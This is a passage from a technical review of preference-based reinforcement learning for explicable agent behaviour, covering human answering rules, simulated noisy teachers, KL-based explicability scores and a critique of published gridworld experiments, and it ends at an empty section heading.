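Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider a further rule, the change in expected return. It adds the value of the segment's last state to the partial return and subtracts the value of its first state. When every action has one certain outcome, this gives the same answers as regret, but when chance plays a part it also rewards good luck. The table gives the answers of the two-path observer under each rule, with $\kappa=1$ for the expectation labels and a constant of 0.0218 for the rules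 based on reward:

| Rule | Picks the detour over a safe edge walk | Picks a safe edge walk over a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation labels | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Regret | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Change in expected return | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Summed reward | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The last two rows agree because both paths start in the same place and end the episode. The rows could differ for shorter segments from the middle of a run.

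The first two rows are close, so if the experimenter uses regret under the believed dynamics to answer "which is better?", the answers will be nearly the same as those to "which is more expected?". The answers will differ only in how luck affects them, unless the synthetic human's own wishes also differ from the reward she thinks the agent is pursuing.

Noise in the simulated answers is useful because an observer's occasional errors can show how large the differences between options are. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth nothing and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 points with equal probability. An observer who compares summed rewards without error always ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points, although the gamble is worthwhile only at 11. The same limitation applies to expectation labels. An errorless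 observer reveals which segment is more probable but not by how much, and Gong and Zhang's objective uses the log-probabilities themselves.

A learner can also assume the wrong rule. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learner that assumes answers are based on summed reward when they are based on regret. Such a learner fits the optimal advantage function, $Q^*-V^*$, and then treats it as a reward. For explicability this is partly intended, because the policy part of the surrogate reward is a kind of advantage.

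### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the rules on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants compared segments from a delivery game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks change the score by smaller amounts. Regret predicted participants' answers better than partial return did, and rewards learned by assuming regret also led to better policies. But the game had no random outcomes, so the experiment couldn't distinguish regret from the change in expected return.

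In 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked whether researchers could bring people closer to whichever rule a learner assumes. They taught every participant the rewards and movements of the same delivery game, and then tried several ways of influencing the answers. The table shows whether the answers fitted the target rule significantly better than those of a control group:

| Intervention | Participants per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
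|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each segment | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in one game, ask about another | 10 | yes | no |
| Change only the question | 9 | yes | no |

Showing people the quantity requires knowing the reward researchers want to learn, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat it as a proof of concept. Teaching was the most effective practical method, but they suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted people. The control group in that experiment was already closer to regret than the trained group was to summed reward, which left less room for improvement.

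The last row is the most relevant to explicability, because an experimenter who wants expectation labels from people usually has only the wording of the question to rely on. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The effects were small. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, neither new wording shifted people significantly towards its target, and the question about immediate outcomes moved them significantly towards regret.

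Participants in this study were not asked which path was more expected, and they had learned the true dynamics, so the study is only indirect evidence about expectation labels. The groups were also small, and the statistical tests compare answers rather than people, so they probably overstate the significance of the results. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that replacing "better" with "more expected" is enough to change what people report. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which annotators changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them. An observer who wants a safer robot might likewise call the safe behaviour "expected" to encourage it.

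Following an answering rule more closely did not always produce a better learned reward. People who had learned to compare summed rewards followed that rule closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward answers leave out. An experimenter choosing an answering rule therefore has to consider both how well it describes people and how much information its labels carry.

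### Six simulated teachers

People also make mistakes, whichever rule they follow. The usual starting point for simulating these is B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Their simulated teacher judges by the task's own reward and processes each question in four steps:

1. It discards the question if the summed reward of both segments is below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$.
2. It calls the segments equal if their summed rewards differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$.
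3. Otherwise it picks a segment by a softmax:

$$P[\sigma^i\succ\sigma^j]=\frac{\exp\big(\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)}{\exp\big(\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)+\exp\big(\kappa\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t^j,a_t^j)\big)}.$$

4. It reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$.

$H$ is the length of the segments. In this formula, the discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to *earlier* steps, so that the teacher mostly remembers the end of a clip. Lee and colleagues start from a perfect teacher and change one setting at a time:

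| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\kappa\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$, no thresholds | always picks the higher total |
| Stochastic | $\kappa=1$ | errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon=0.1$ | reverses one answer in ten |
| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | refuses pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Ties | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | calls close pairs equal |
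| Short-sighted | $\gamma=0.9$ | judges mainly by the last steps |

With $\gamma=0.9$ and segments of 50 steps, the last ten steps get about 65% of the weight. The thresholds adapt to the agent's progress through the formula

$$\delta=\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\times 0.1,$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. If an agent earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, for example, a teacher comparing 50-step segments treats differences below 2.5 points as ties. As the agent improves, the teacher becomes harder to satisfy.

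Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers did the most harm. Both algorithms they tested learned fairly well from the oracle, the skipping teacher and the teacher that allowed ties, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Softening the labels slightly, so that the learner never treated an answer as certain, helped only marginally. On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, skipping and allowing ties worked better than the oracle's perfect answers. This suggests that forcing a choice between nearly equal segments can hurt even when the choice is correct.

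The results for the stochastic teacher are hard to compare across tasks because the same teacher can be unreliable on one task and nearly perfect on another. Lee and colleagues adapt the thresholds to each task's reward scale, but they set $\kappa$ to 1 for every task. With that value, the teacher gives the right answer 88% of the time when the summed rewards differ by two points, and almost always when they differ by twenty.

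The experimenter can easily adapt the six teachers to expectation labels by replacing each step's reward with the step's log-probability under the human's model. A skipping teacher would then refuse to compare two segments if she found both very unexpected. The threshold formula needs to change, because log-probabilities are usually negative and the agent's average return doesn't indicate their size. It would be more sensible to base the threshold on the spread of $\ell(\sigma)$ over recent segments.

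### Errors that depend on the behaviour

B-Pref's mistaken teacher is equally likely to err on every pair. Real annotators probably err more on some pairs than on others, for instance when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ that gives the probability of a reversed answer for each pair. A constant $N$ reproduces the mistaken teacher. In their other teachers, errors fall on particular pairs:

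- pairs of similar trajectories, measured either directly or after a neural network has compressed them
- pairs that differ in the size of some feature, such as the torque at a robot's joints
- pairs for which the learner's current reward model predicts nearly equal returns
- pairs that combine uncertainty in the reward model with either similarity or a difference in features

Li and colleagues trained agents on three simulated walking and running tasks with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the answers wrong. They mainly used a learning method designed for unreliable teachers, which *RIME* (2024) introduced under the same name. RIME trusts an answer that its current reward model already considers likely, and it reverses answers that strongly contradict the model. Its own experiments used B-Pref's mistaken teacher, whose errors are spread evenly. The mean returns on a running task, HalfCheetah, show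 how much the placement of errors can matter:

| Where the errors fall | 10% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 652 | 309 |
| Similar trajectories | 585 | 270 |
| Differences in torque | 642 | 114 |
| Pairs the learner is unsure of | 550 | 2 |
| Similar pairs the learner is unsure of | 562 | 0 |

When the reward model considers both answers about equally likely, a wrong one doesn't stand out, so RIME has little chance of catching it. Common ways of choosing questions may make this worse. On the four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues got the best results by asking about the pairs on which the learner was least certain, and Gong and Zhang choose their questions in a similar way. If people are also unreliable on those pairs, choosing questions this way will produce more wrong answers.

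At the 10% level, errors that depended on behaviour led to lower returns than random errors in 83% of the comparisons across the three tasks. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, since each result averages only five runs and the runs varied widely. The pattern also reversed in some cases. On the Walker task with 40% of answers wrong, agents had returns of 360 when the errors fell on similar trajectories but 120 when they fell at random. Li and colleagues' explanation is that confusing similar trajectories does little damage because they tend to have similar rewards. The stochastic teacher in B-Pref already errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, and learners allow for this by assuming a softmax model of the answers. Errors do more harm when the segments look alike, or confuse the learner, but differ in value.

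Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no explicit step for removing errors. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on the four-legged task. They conclude that a method built for noisy answers can do worse than methods that are not. The HalfCheetah figure supports this well, but the other two are weaker evidence, because each of four equally good methods would fail to come first 75% of the time. By that measure, RIME did better than average on Walker and the four-legged task, though not reliably enough for an experimenter to assume that it will handle human errors.

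These patterns of error are assumptions, and Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often people make such mistakes. They did test one kind of real teacher, asking three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen 2.5 VL to compare images from two tasks. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters gave wrong answers 45.8%, 7.0% and 0.8% of the time. On a task in which a robot arm moves a football into a goal, the rates were 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6%, and no agent learned the task.

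The smallest model's answers on CartPole were only slightly better than coin flips, yet the agent trained on them scored −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on random errors at the same rate. Li and colleagues say this is because most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical images. The result fits their account of errors on similar trajectories, but the evidence is weak, because the agents trained on random errors did better with the two larger models, and they ran each of those models only once. Newer models may also have lower error rates.

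### Wrong answers and wrong beliefs

The teachers in B-Pref judge by the right standard but sometimes report the result wrongly, whereas an observer with a false belief can report her judgement perfectly and still differ from the truth every time. If random reversals affect fewer than half the answers, they shrink the majority but don't overturn it. For example, if a teacher who makes no other errors reverses 10% of its answers independently, the majority of eleven answers to the same question is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if an observer wrongly believes the edge path is slippery, repeating the question only makes the learner more certain that she expects the detour.

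In an explicability experiment, the agent has to learn the observer's false belief but not her answering errors, so methods that remove errors are risky. For example, if an observer is wrong only about ice and few segments show ice, her answers about it may contradict a reward model fitted mostly to other situations. A method like RIME could then reverse those answers as mistakes. An experimenter who uses such a method should check how many of the reversed answers accurately reflected the false belief.

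Answering errors are even harder to distinguish from false beliefs when they depend on the behaviour being judged. A teacher who always misjudges movements with high torque can give the same labels as an observer who believes that high torque makes the robot unstable. No learning method can distinguish the two using only those labels, but the experimenter can because she wrote the program. She should therefore put answering errors only in the label-generating model, and the false belief in both that model and the scoring model. Otherwise the agent will get credit for reproducing the observer's answering errors as well as her expectations.

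## Scoring a policy against the synthetic human

After training, the experimenter needs a score for how closely the policy matches the synthetic human's expectations. Researchers in classical planning devised such scores first. They could measure the distance between the agent's plan and the plan the observer expected.

### Distance from an expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues use three distances, each running from 0 for identical plans to 1 for completely different ones:

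- Action distance is one minus the number of different actions the plans share, divided by the number that occur in either.
- Causal link distance makes the same calculation for causal links. A link consists of an action, a fact that the action makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact.
- State sequence distance compares the states step by step. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as a complete mismatch.

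No single distance is enough to compare a policy's plan with the expected one. In one example, a self-driving car changes lanes in three sideways moves and then switches on its indicator. The expected plan has the same actions but starts with the indicator, so the action distance, which ignores order, is zero. The state sequence distance detects the mistake because the indicator is off in states where the observer expected it to be on.

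Kulkarni and colleagues fitted a score to people's ratings to find out how much each distance matters to them. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulations of the car carrying out 40 plans and marked each action as explicable or not. Four people rated each plan, giving 159 ratings, and a plan's score was the share of its actions that the rater marked explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. A modeller built the human's model from the majority answers, leaving out two questions that divided the group. A planner derived the expected plans from this model, and the researchers measured the distances from each of the car's plans to the closest expected one.

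They then tried several methods of predicting the ratings from the three distances. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It had an $R^2$ of 0.90, meaning it accounted for 90% of the variation in the ratings. In a second domain, where a robot delivers drinks and parcels, it had an $R^2$ of 0.75 with 40 ratings. Ridge regression, which assumes a linear relationship, had values of 0.54 and 0.31 respectively. Kulkarni and colleagues don't say whether they tested the methods on ratings that weren't used for fitting, which matters because a random forest can fit its training data very closely.

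The follow-up studies are better evidence. A planner used the fitted score to search for explicable plans on 13 new driving problems, and ten people rated these plans above the lowest-cost plans on all 13. The explicable plan had a higher cost on seven of the problems. Nine people rated plans for eight new delivery problems and again rated the explicable plans higher.

The share of explicable actions is a crude target, though. One bizarre action lowers the score to 0.75 in a four-step plan but only to 0.95 in a twenty-step plan, no matter how alarming the action is. A policy in a stochastic environment also has no single plan to compare.

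### Comparing distributions of trajectories

Gong and Zhang first consider scoring a policy by the average probability that the human's model gives to the agent's trajectories. They reject this because they want each trajectory to appear about as often as the observer expects, and an agent could get the highest average by always repeating her most probable one. They choose the negative Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

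$$\mathcal{E}=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_A\,\|\,p_A^H)=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\left[\log\frac{p_A(\tau)}{p_A^H(\tau)}\right].$$

Here $p_A$ is the distribution of trajectories $\tau$ that the policy produces under the true dynamics, and $p_A^H$ is the distribution the observer expects. The score is zero if the two are identical and negative otherwise.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of every action and every transition. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the starting state cancels because both models share the same starting distribution. This leaves

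$$\mathcal{E}=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_A^H(a_t\mid s_t)}+\log\frac{T_A(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T_A^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right].$$

The first fraction measures how far the agent's choices differ from the expected ones, and the second measures how far the world differs from the observer's beliefs. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives a similar expression for ordinary reinforcement learning, where both distributions have the same dynamics, so the second fraction cancels. It remains in an explicability experiment because the experimenter has made the dynamics differ.

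In the two-path task, the observer gives the detour a probability of 0.8, a safe walk along the edge 0.133 and a fall 0.067. The agent never really falls. The table splits the score of four policies into the part due to their choices and the part due to the dynamics:

| Policy | Return | Choices | Dynamics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the edge | 97 | −1.61 | −0.41 | −2.01 |
| Always the detour | 95 | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
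| Edge in 1/5 of runs | 95.4 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Edge in 1/7 of runs | 95.3 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

(The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

No policy can score zero, because the observer expects a fall in one run out of fifteen and falls never happen. An agent that takes the edge in one run out of seven gets the best possible score, −0.07. An agent that copies the expected policy takes the edge in one run out of five and scores slightly worse. Each walk along the edge shows the observer that the path is safer than she thought, so the agent scores better by walking there a little less often than she expects. Gong and Zhang point out this incentive to avoid places where the two models' dynamics differ.

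The order of the two distributions in the formula matters. As written, the formula penalises an agent for doing things the observer thinks improbable, but only mildly for never doing something she expects to happen occasionally. Swapping them would give every policy in this task a score of minus infinity, because none produces the falls she expects.

KL divergence also doesn't measure how closely a behaviour resembles the expected one. The drone's observer may find the zigzag and the curve about equally improbable, and the two are then likely to score similarly, although the zigzag looks more like the flight she expected. Gong and Zhang describe similarity between plans as a separate and equally important aspect of explicability, and leave combining it with their score to future work.

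### Estimating the score from rollouts

With more than a handful of possible trajectories, the experimenter has to estimate the score from rollouts, which are runs of the finished policy:

1. Run the policy many times under the true dynamics.
2. For each run, add up the two log-ratios over all its steps.
3. Average the totals and reverse the sign.

The calculation needs the true transition probabilities as well as the believed ones. The experimenter wrote the simulator, so they should use its exact probabilities, even if the agent had to learn an approximation.

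An estimate from a few rollouts can be badly wrong. An agent that takes each path half the time has a true score of −0.43, but each rollout contributes +0.47 if it takes the detour and −1.32 if it takes the edge. With ten rollouts, the estimate is positive about one time in twenty, although no true score can be positive. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is 0.09.

Events that the observer thinks are impossible cause more trouble. Suppose she is certain that the edge is safe, but the agent falls there one time in three. Her model gives a fall zero probability, so an agent that always takes the edge scores minus infinity, and so does one that takes it once in a thousand runs. A hundred rollouts of the second agent would usually include no falls, so the experimenter would report a respectable finite score.

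Setting a minimum for the observer's probabilities keeps the score finite, but the score then depends on the minimum chosen. In this reversed case, the score for always taking the edge is −2.34 with a minimum of one in a thousand and −4.64 with a minimum of one in a million. The score for the detour is about −0.72 with either minimum.

### The reconciliation weight

The reconciliation weight $\lambda$ sets how many points of reward the agent will give up to lower its score by one unit. In the original two-path task, the combined objective is $97-2.01\lambda$ for the edge and $95-0.22\lambda$ for the detour. The detour is better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.12.

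An agent that may choose at random changes its behaviour more gradually. If it takes the edge in a share $q$ of its runs, the best share satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{6}\,e^{2/\lambda}.$$

This gives 90% of runs on the edge when $\lambda=0.5$, 50% when $\lambda=1.12$ and 31% when $\lambda=2$. The share approaches one in seven as $\lambda$ grows, because the score then outweighs everything else.

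A value of $\lambda$ has no meaning outside its own task. If the designer multiplied the agent's rewards by ten and the observer's expectations stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 1.12 to 11.2. The threshold also depends on how noisy the observer is. Doubling her rationality constant would lower it to 0.63. Gong and Zhang tune $\lambda$ by hand for each domain, so a reader needs results for a range of values to judge how much depends on the tuning.

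### How the surrogate reward enters

The experimenter can calculate the score from the human's model, but the agent can't, because it has only the surrogate reward $u_H$ learned from labels. Gong and Zhang therefore rearrange the score. They collect the terms about the observer into $u_H$, which stands for $\log T_A^H+\log\pi_A^H$, and the remaining terms become two entropies. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is zero for a certain outcome and 0.69 for a fair coin. The agent then maximises

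$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_A}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[r_A+\lambda\big(u_H+\mathcal{H}[T_A(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)]+\mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)]\big)\Big].$$

This only approximates the score plus the return, because the discount factor now also applies to the surrogate reward and the entropies. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty for a surprising action at step 100 is 37% of the penalty for the same action at the start, while the score counts both in full.

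The last term, policy entropy, is familiar from maximum entropy reinforcement learning, where it encourages exploration. The term before it, environment entropy, is unusual. Gong and Zhang write that it draws the agent towards more random parts of the environment, where its choices matter less and its trajectory is more likely to match the observer's expectation.

That account is misleading if one reads the entropy term on its own, because with an accurate $u_H$ the two together can never make randomness attractive in itself. Suppose a gust sends the drone left or right with equal probability, and the observer knows this. The entropy adds 0.69, but $u_H$ includes the logarithm of one half, which subtracts the same amount, so the gust has no net effect. If she is wrong about the gust's probabilities, the net effect is negative.

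If $u_H$ has the wrong scale, the agent can earn a bonus for flying through gusts. At half its proper size, $u_H$ subtracts only 0.35 for a gust, which leaves the agent a bonus of 0.35 each time it flies through one. Noisy labels or normalisation can shrink $u_H$ in this way. An experimenter who sees an agent lingering in windy places should check the scale of the surrogate reward before concluding that the observer expected the agent to be there.

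### Is the surrogate reward unique?

Gong and Zhang state that exactly one function $u_H$ reproduces the expected distribution of trajectories. Their proof sets the sum of $u_H$ over a trajectory equal to the trajectory's log-probability plus a constant. A one-step trajectory then determines $u_H$ for that step, and longer trajectories show that the constant must be zero.

The proof has a gap because the log-probability of a transition, $\log T_A^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, depends on the next state, but $u_H(s_t,a_t)$ doesn't. When the agent steps onto the edge, the observer assigns a probability of two thirds to safe passage and one third to a fall. The logarithms are −0.41 and −1.10, and a function of only the current state and action can't equal both. So if the observer believes outcomes are random, generally no function of this form satisfies the equation for single steps, let alone a unique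 one. The network that Gong and Zhang train has the same problem, since it also receives only the state and action.

Policy search can tolerate this, because it needs only averages. The function

$$\bar u_H(s,a)=\log\pi_A^H(a\mid s)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_A(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\log T_A^H(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

depends only on the state and action, and it gives every policy the same expected total as the full log-probabilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general version: two rewards with the same average over next states give every action the same long-run value. A network fitted to labels won't find exactly this average, since it learns from comparisons and the softmax isn't linear, but it may come close.

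The average is correct only for the dynamics the experimenter used to calculate it. On the safe edge, the believed transition contributes −0.41. If the edge became as slippery as the observer thinks, the correct contribution would be −0.64, and the old function would be wrong even though her beliefs hadn't changed. Giving the network the next state as a third input would avoid this problem.

It would also bring the uniqueness claim closer to a known result. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the next state, softmax comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. This supports Gong and Zhang's conclusion, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and that any two fragments can be compared, including a single transition and an empty trajectory.

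Comparisons of complete trajectories determine less about the reward. One can assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. These additions cancel along a trajectory except at its ends, so the comparisons do not change if $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that such comparisons fix the total return up to a constant but not necessarily the reward at each step. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a learner that sees only expert behaviour faces a similar ambiguity. This ambiguity does little harm in training because the additions leave the best policy unchanged.

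Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique function might require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible. They also normalise the learned reward, so the function their agents use is not the one in the proposition. It may still guide the agent well, but its total over a trajectory is not a log-probability, so an experimenter shouldn't report that total as the explicability score.

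### Rewarding the most expected trajectory

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, object that $\lambda$ has to be set by trial and error because rewards and entropies are on different scales. Their agent maximises only the expected total of $u_H$, but must keep its task return above a limit $d_0$ and each safety cost below its own limit.

A limit on return is easier to explain to an engineer than an exchange rate between points and log-probabilities. The two-path agent always takes the detour with $d_0=95$, but has to take the edge in half its runs with $d_0=96$. In one of Hanni and colleagues' simulated tasks, the user expects the agent to press two buttons before going to its goal. Adding the limit on return made the agent press only the nearer button instead of both. However, the limits on return and safety can conflict, and Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing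 the limit on return when they do.

Hanni and colleagues drop both entropy terms because these would need their own scaling constants. They say the resulting objective maximises the probability of the most expected trajectory the agent can generate, and favours a narrower distribution than the original. In the two-path task with no binding limit, the agent always takes the detour instead of mixing the paths. That seems a small loss, and many designers would prefer an agent that behaves consistently.

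Leaving out environment entropy matters more. Suppose the observer expects route A with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.4. She knows that a single gust on route A blows left or right with equal probability, so each of its two possible trajectories has a probability of 0.3. Route B has only one trajectory, whose probability of 0.4 is the highest of the three. An agent without the entropy terms therefore chooses route B, even though the observer thinks route A is more likely. The KL score is higher for always taking route A (−0.51) than for always taking route B (−0.92).

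With continuous states, the change also makes the objective depend on units. Units cancel in the KL score because it divides one density by another, but they don't cancel in a log-density alone. Measuring a two-dimensional position in centimetres instead of metres lowers the log-density by 9.2 at every step, which would make an agent avoid long trajectories for no good reason. Normalising $u_H$ may hide the problem.

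### What to report

Papers should report return and explicability score in separate columns, since their weighted sum changes with $\lambda$. The explicability score is also hard to interpret without reference points. Two that are easy to calculate are the score of an agent trained on task reward alone and the score of the expected policy run under the true dynamics. In the two-path task these are −2.01 and −0.08, so a method scoring −0.22 has closed most of the gap. Papers should also give the formula they use to calculate the score. The negative of a KL divergence can't be positive, yet Gong and Zhang report average explicability values as high as 94.87, so their table must contain a different quantity or include an additional term.

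Readers also need to see sample trajectories, because very different behaviours can get the same score. An agent that never takes the edge scores −0.22, and so does one that takes it in 37% of its runs. Splitting the score into choices and dynamics shows whether the agent chose something unexpected or the environment responded unexpectedly.

The spread across rollouts measures the randomness of the environment and the policy, but it doesn't show whether training with different random seeds would produce a similar policy. To test that, the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure, including the simulated labelling, and report the spread of the resulting scores. Hanni and colleagues average three runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side. Ten runs would reduce this to about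 0.7, and with a synthetic human the additional labels require almost no extra work.

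## Two published experiments examined

Gong and Zhang tested Explicable Policy Search (EPS) on a synthetic human with all the parts described so far: a false belief about the dynamics, labels that follow from it, and a score that uses the same model. This experiment can show whether an expectation reaches the agent through labels. Hanni and colleagues later added safety limits to the method and tested it with surrogate rewards that they assumed the agent had already learned, so their experiment can only show whether an agent that already has the expectation can act on it safely.

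### Four maps and a mistaken observer

All four navigation tasks use a 7-by-7 grid, but the agent can stop anywhere on it, not just at the centre of a cell. At each step it chooses a speed and a direction. It starts in the upper left corner. Besides the rewards for the goal, the pit and each step, it earns something for every move that brings it closer to the goal. Gong and Zhang number the maps D1 to D4:

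| Map | Layout | True dynamics | Observer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A pit, with the goal in the upper right corner | Movement is equally noisy everywhere | Movement is noisier near the pit, so falls are more likely there |
| D2 | As D1, but with the pit one block lower and a route on either side of it | As D1 | As D1 |
| D3 | The goal is at the bottom right. An icy route along the top has a pit at its end, and a sandy route runs down the left | The agent moves well on ice and gets stuck in sand | The agent slips on ice, may fall into the pit when close to it, and crosses sand easily |
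| D4 | As D3 | The agent moves well on ice and slowly on sand | As D3 |

The observer and the agent have the same reward, so all their disagreement comes from the dynamics. D1 and D2 leave room for a compromise between the shortest route and the one the observer expects. On D3 and D4, an impassable block separates the two routes, so the agent has to choose one. The observer's beliefs are the same on D3 and D4, so a change of route between them probably comes from the sand.

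The comparison would be cleaner with the same reconciliation weight, $\lambda$, on both maps. Gong and Zhang tuned it by hand for each map to bring out the differences from other methods, and they give only the range, 2.0 to 2.8. The paper and its supplement also leave out the believed chance of slipping, the observer's rationality constant, the length of the segments and the number of labels. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these in the accompanying code.

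### How the agent learned

Training follows the usual loop of acting, labelling and fitting a reward, with two additions. A second neural network learns the true dynamics by predicting the mean and spread of the agent's next position. The agent needs these predictions to calculate the environment entropy. The program also recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the surrogate reward changes, so that the agent doesn't learn from outdated values.

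The agent updates its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. The first of three baselines was SAC with the engineered reward alone, without any input from the observer. The second, DRLHP, is the method of Christiano and colleagues with expectation labels in place of preferences, and it does not use the engineered reward. The third, policy shaping, trains one policy with each of the first two methods and multiplies the policies' action probabilities.

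### What the agents did

On D1 and D2, the SAC agent took the shortest path, while the EPS agent made a detour around the pit. Both took the icy route on D3. On D4, SAC took the ice again but EPS crossed the sand, as the observer expected. The averages over 100 rollouts were:

| Map | Measure | EPS | SAC | DRLHP | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Return | 95.53 | 97.46 | 74.51 | 93.91 |
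| D1 | Explicability | 94.87 | 92.57 | 73.01 | 89.17 |
| D2 | Return | 94.07 | 95.65 | 23.28 | 95.55 |
| D2 | Explicability | 92.10 | 91.00 | 20.94 | 90.66 |
| D3 | Return | 96.80 | 94.47 | −50.76 | −178.76 |
| D3 | Explicability | 94.72 | 91.88 | −50.79 | −181.46 |
| D4 | Return | 92.37 | 93.27 | 26.52 | 90.11 |
| D4 | Explicability | 92.17 | 90.77 | 26.49 | 90.11 |

EPS has the highest reported explicability on every map. Its return ranks first on D3, second on D1 and D4, and third on D2.

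Gong and Zhang explain the different choices on D3 and D4 by how much reward the agent would lose by taking the observer's route. The table gives a rough estimate of each loss. On D3, policy shaping got stuck and scored 276 points less than EPS. With $\lambda$ at 2.8, a route that loses this much reward would have to raise the explicability score by about 98 to be worth taking. On D4, EPS scored only 0.90 points less than SAC, and with $\lambda$ at 2.0 an improvement of 0.45 is enough to offset that. These estimates ignore discounting and the normalisation of the surrogate reward, but the two losses differ so much that the exact value of $\lambda$ hardly matters.

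The observer expects the agent to cross the sand on D3 easily, so if it tried to cross, every step on which it failed to move would surprise her and the KL score would penalise it. The surrogate reward may not have captured this. Gong and Zhang show a single picture of the learned function for both D3 and D4. If one function did serve both maps, it couldn't reflect the difference in the sand, and only the engineered reward kept the agent on the ice.

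Policy shaping failed on D3 because its two policies disagreed. If one gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying them leaves the agent choosing at random. A weight can help if it is applied as an exponent, although Gong and Zhang write that no value of $\lambda$ would change this. For example, taking the square root of the second policy's probabilities before multiplying gives 0.25 and 0.75, which favours the action with the higher task reward. EPS had a weight tuned for each map and policy shaping had none, so the failure on D3 is weak evidence of how well a tuned version would do.

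DRLHP did badly everywhere, which Gong and Zhang attribute to the difficulty of learning from preferences when rewards are sparse or delayed. That explanation doesn't quite fit their definition of the surrogate reward, which gives every step a value according to how much the observer expected it. The result could also be due to too few labels, or to the constant in the learned reward that comparisons of equal length leave undetermined. If that constant is wrong, an agent with no other reward has nothing to correct it.

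### Two controls

Gong and Zhang repeated the training with an observer who knew the true dynamics. The EPS agent then behaved like the SAC agent on all four maps and learned slightly faster, because the surrogate reward now gave it useful guidance. The detours from the shortest path disappeared along with the false belief, which suggests that the belief had caused them rather than noise in the surrogate reward.

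Gong makes the stronger claim that the method reduces to standard reinforcement learning when the observer's beliefs are accurate and the rewards agree. This is only approximately true with a noisily rational observer. In the two-path task with a correct observer and $\lambda=2$, the best policy for the combined objective takes the edge in 74% of runs, whereas an agent that maximises the return always takes it. A difference like this could easily go unnoticed in a few drawn trajectories.

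The other control was a sweep of $\lambda$ from 0.0 to 3.0. At low values the agent behaved more like SAC, and at high values it came closer to the observer's expectation. Gong and Zhang report this trend for every map but show only trajectories, with no returns or scores. The trajectories show that $\lambda$ works in the intended direction, but a designer can't tell from them how much return the agent gives up for each improvement, or how close the agent on D3 ever comes to crossing the sand.

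### What the printed scores could mean

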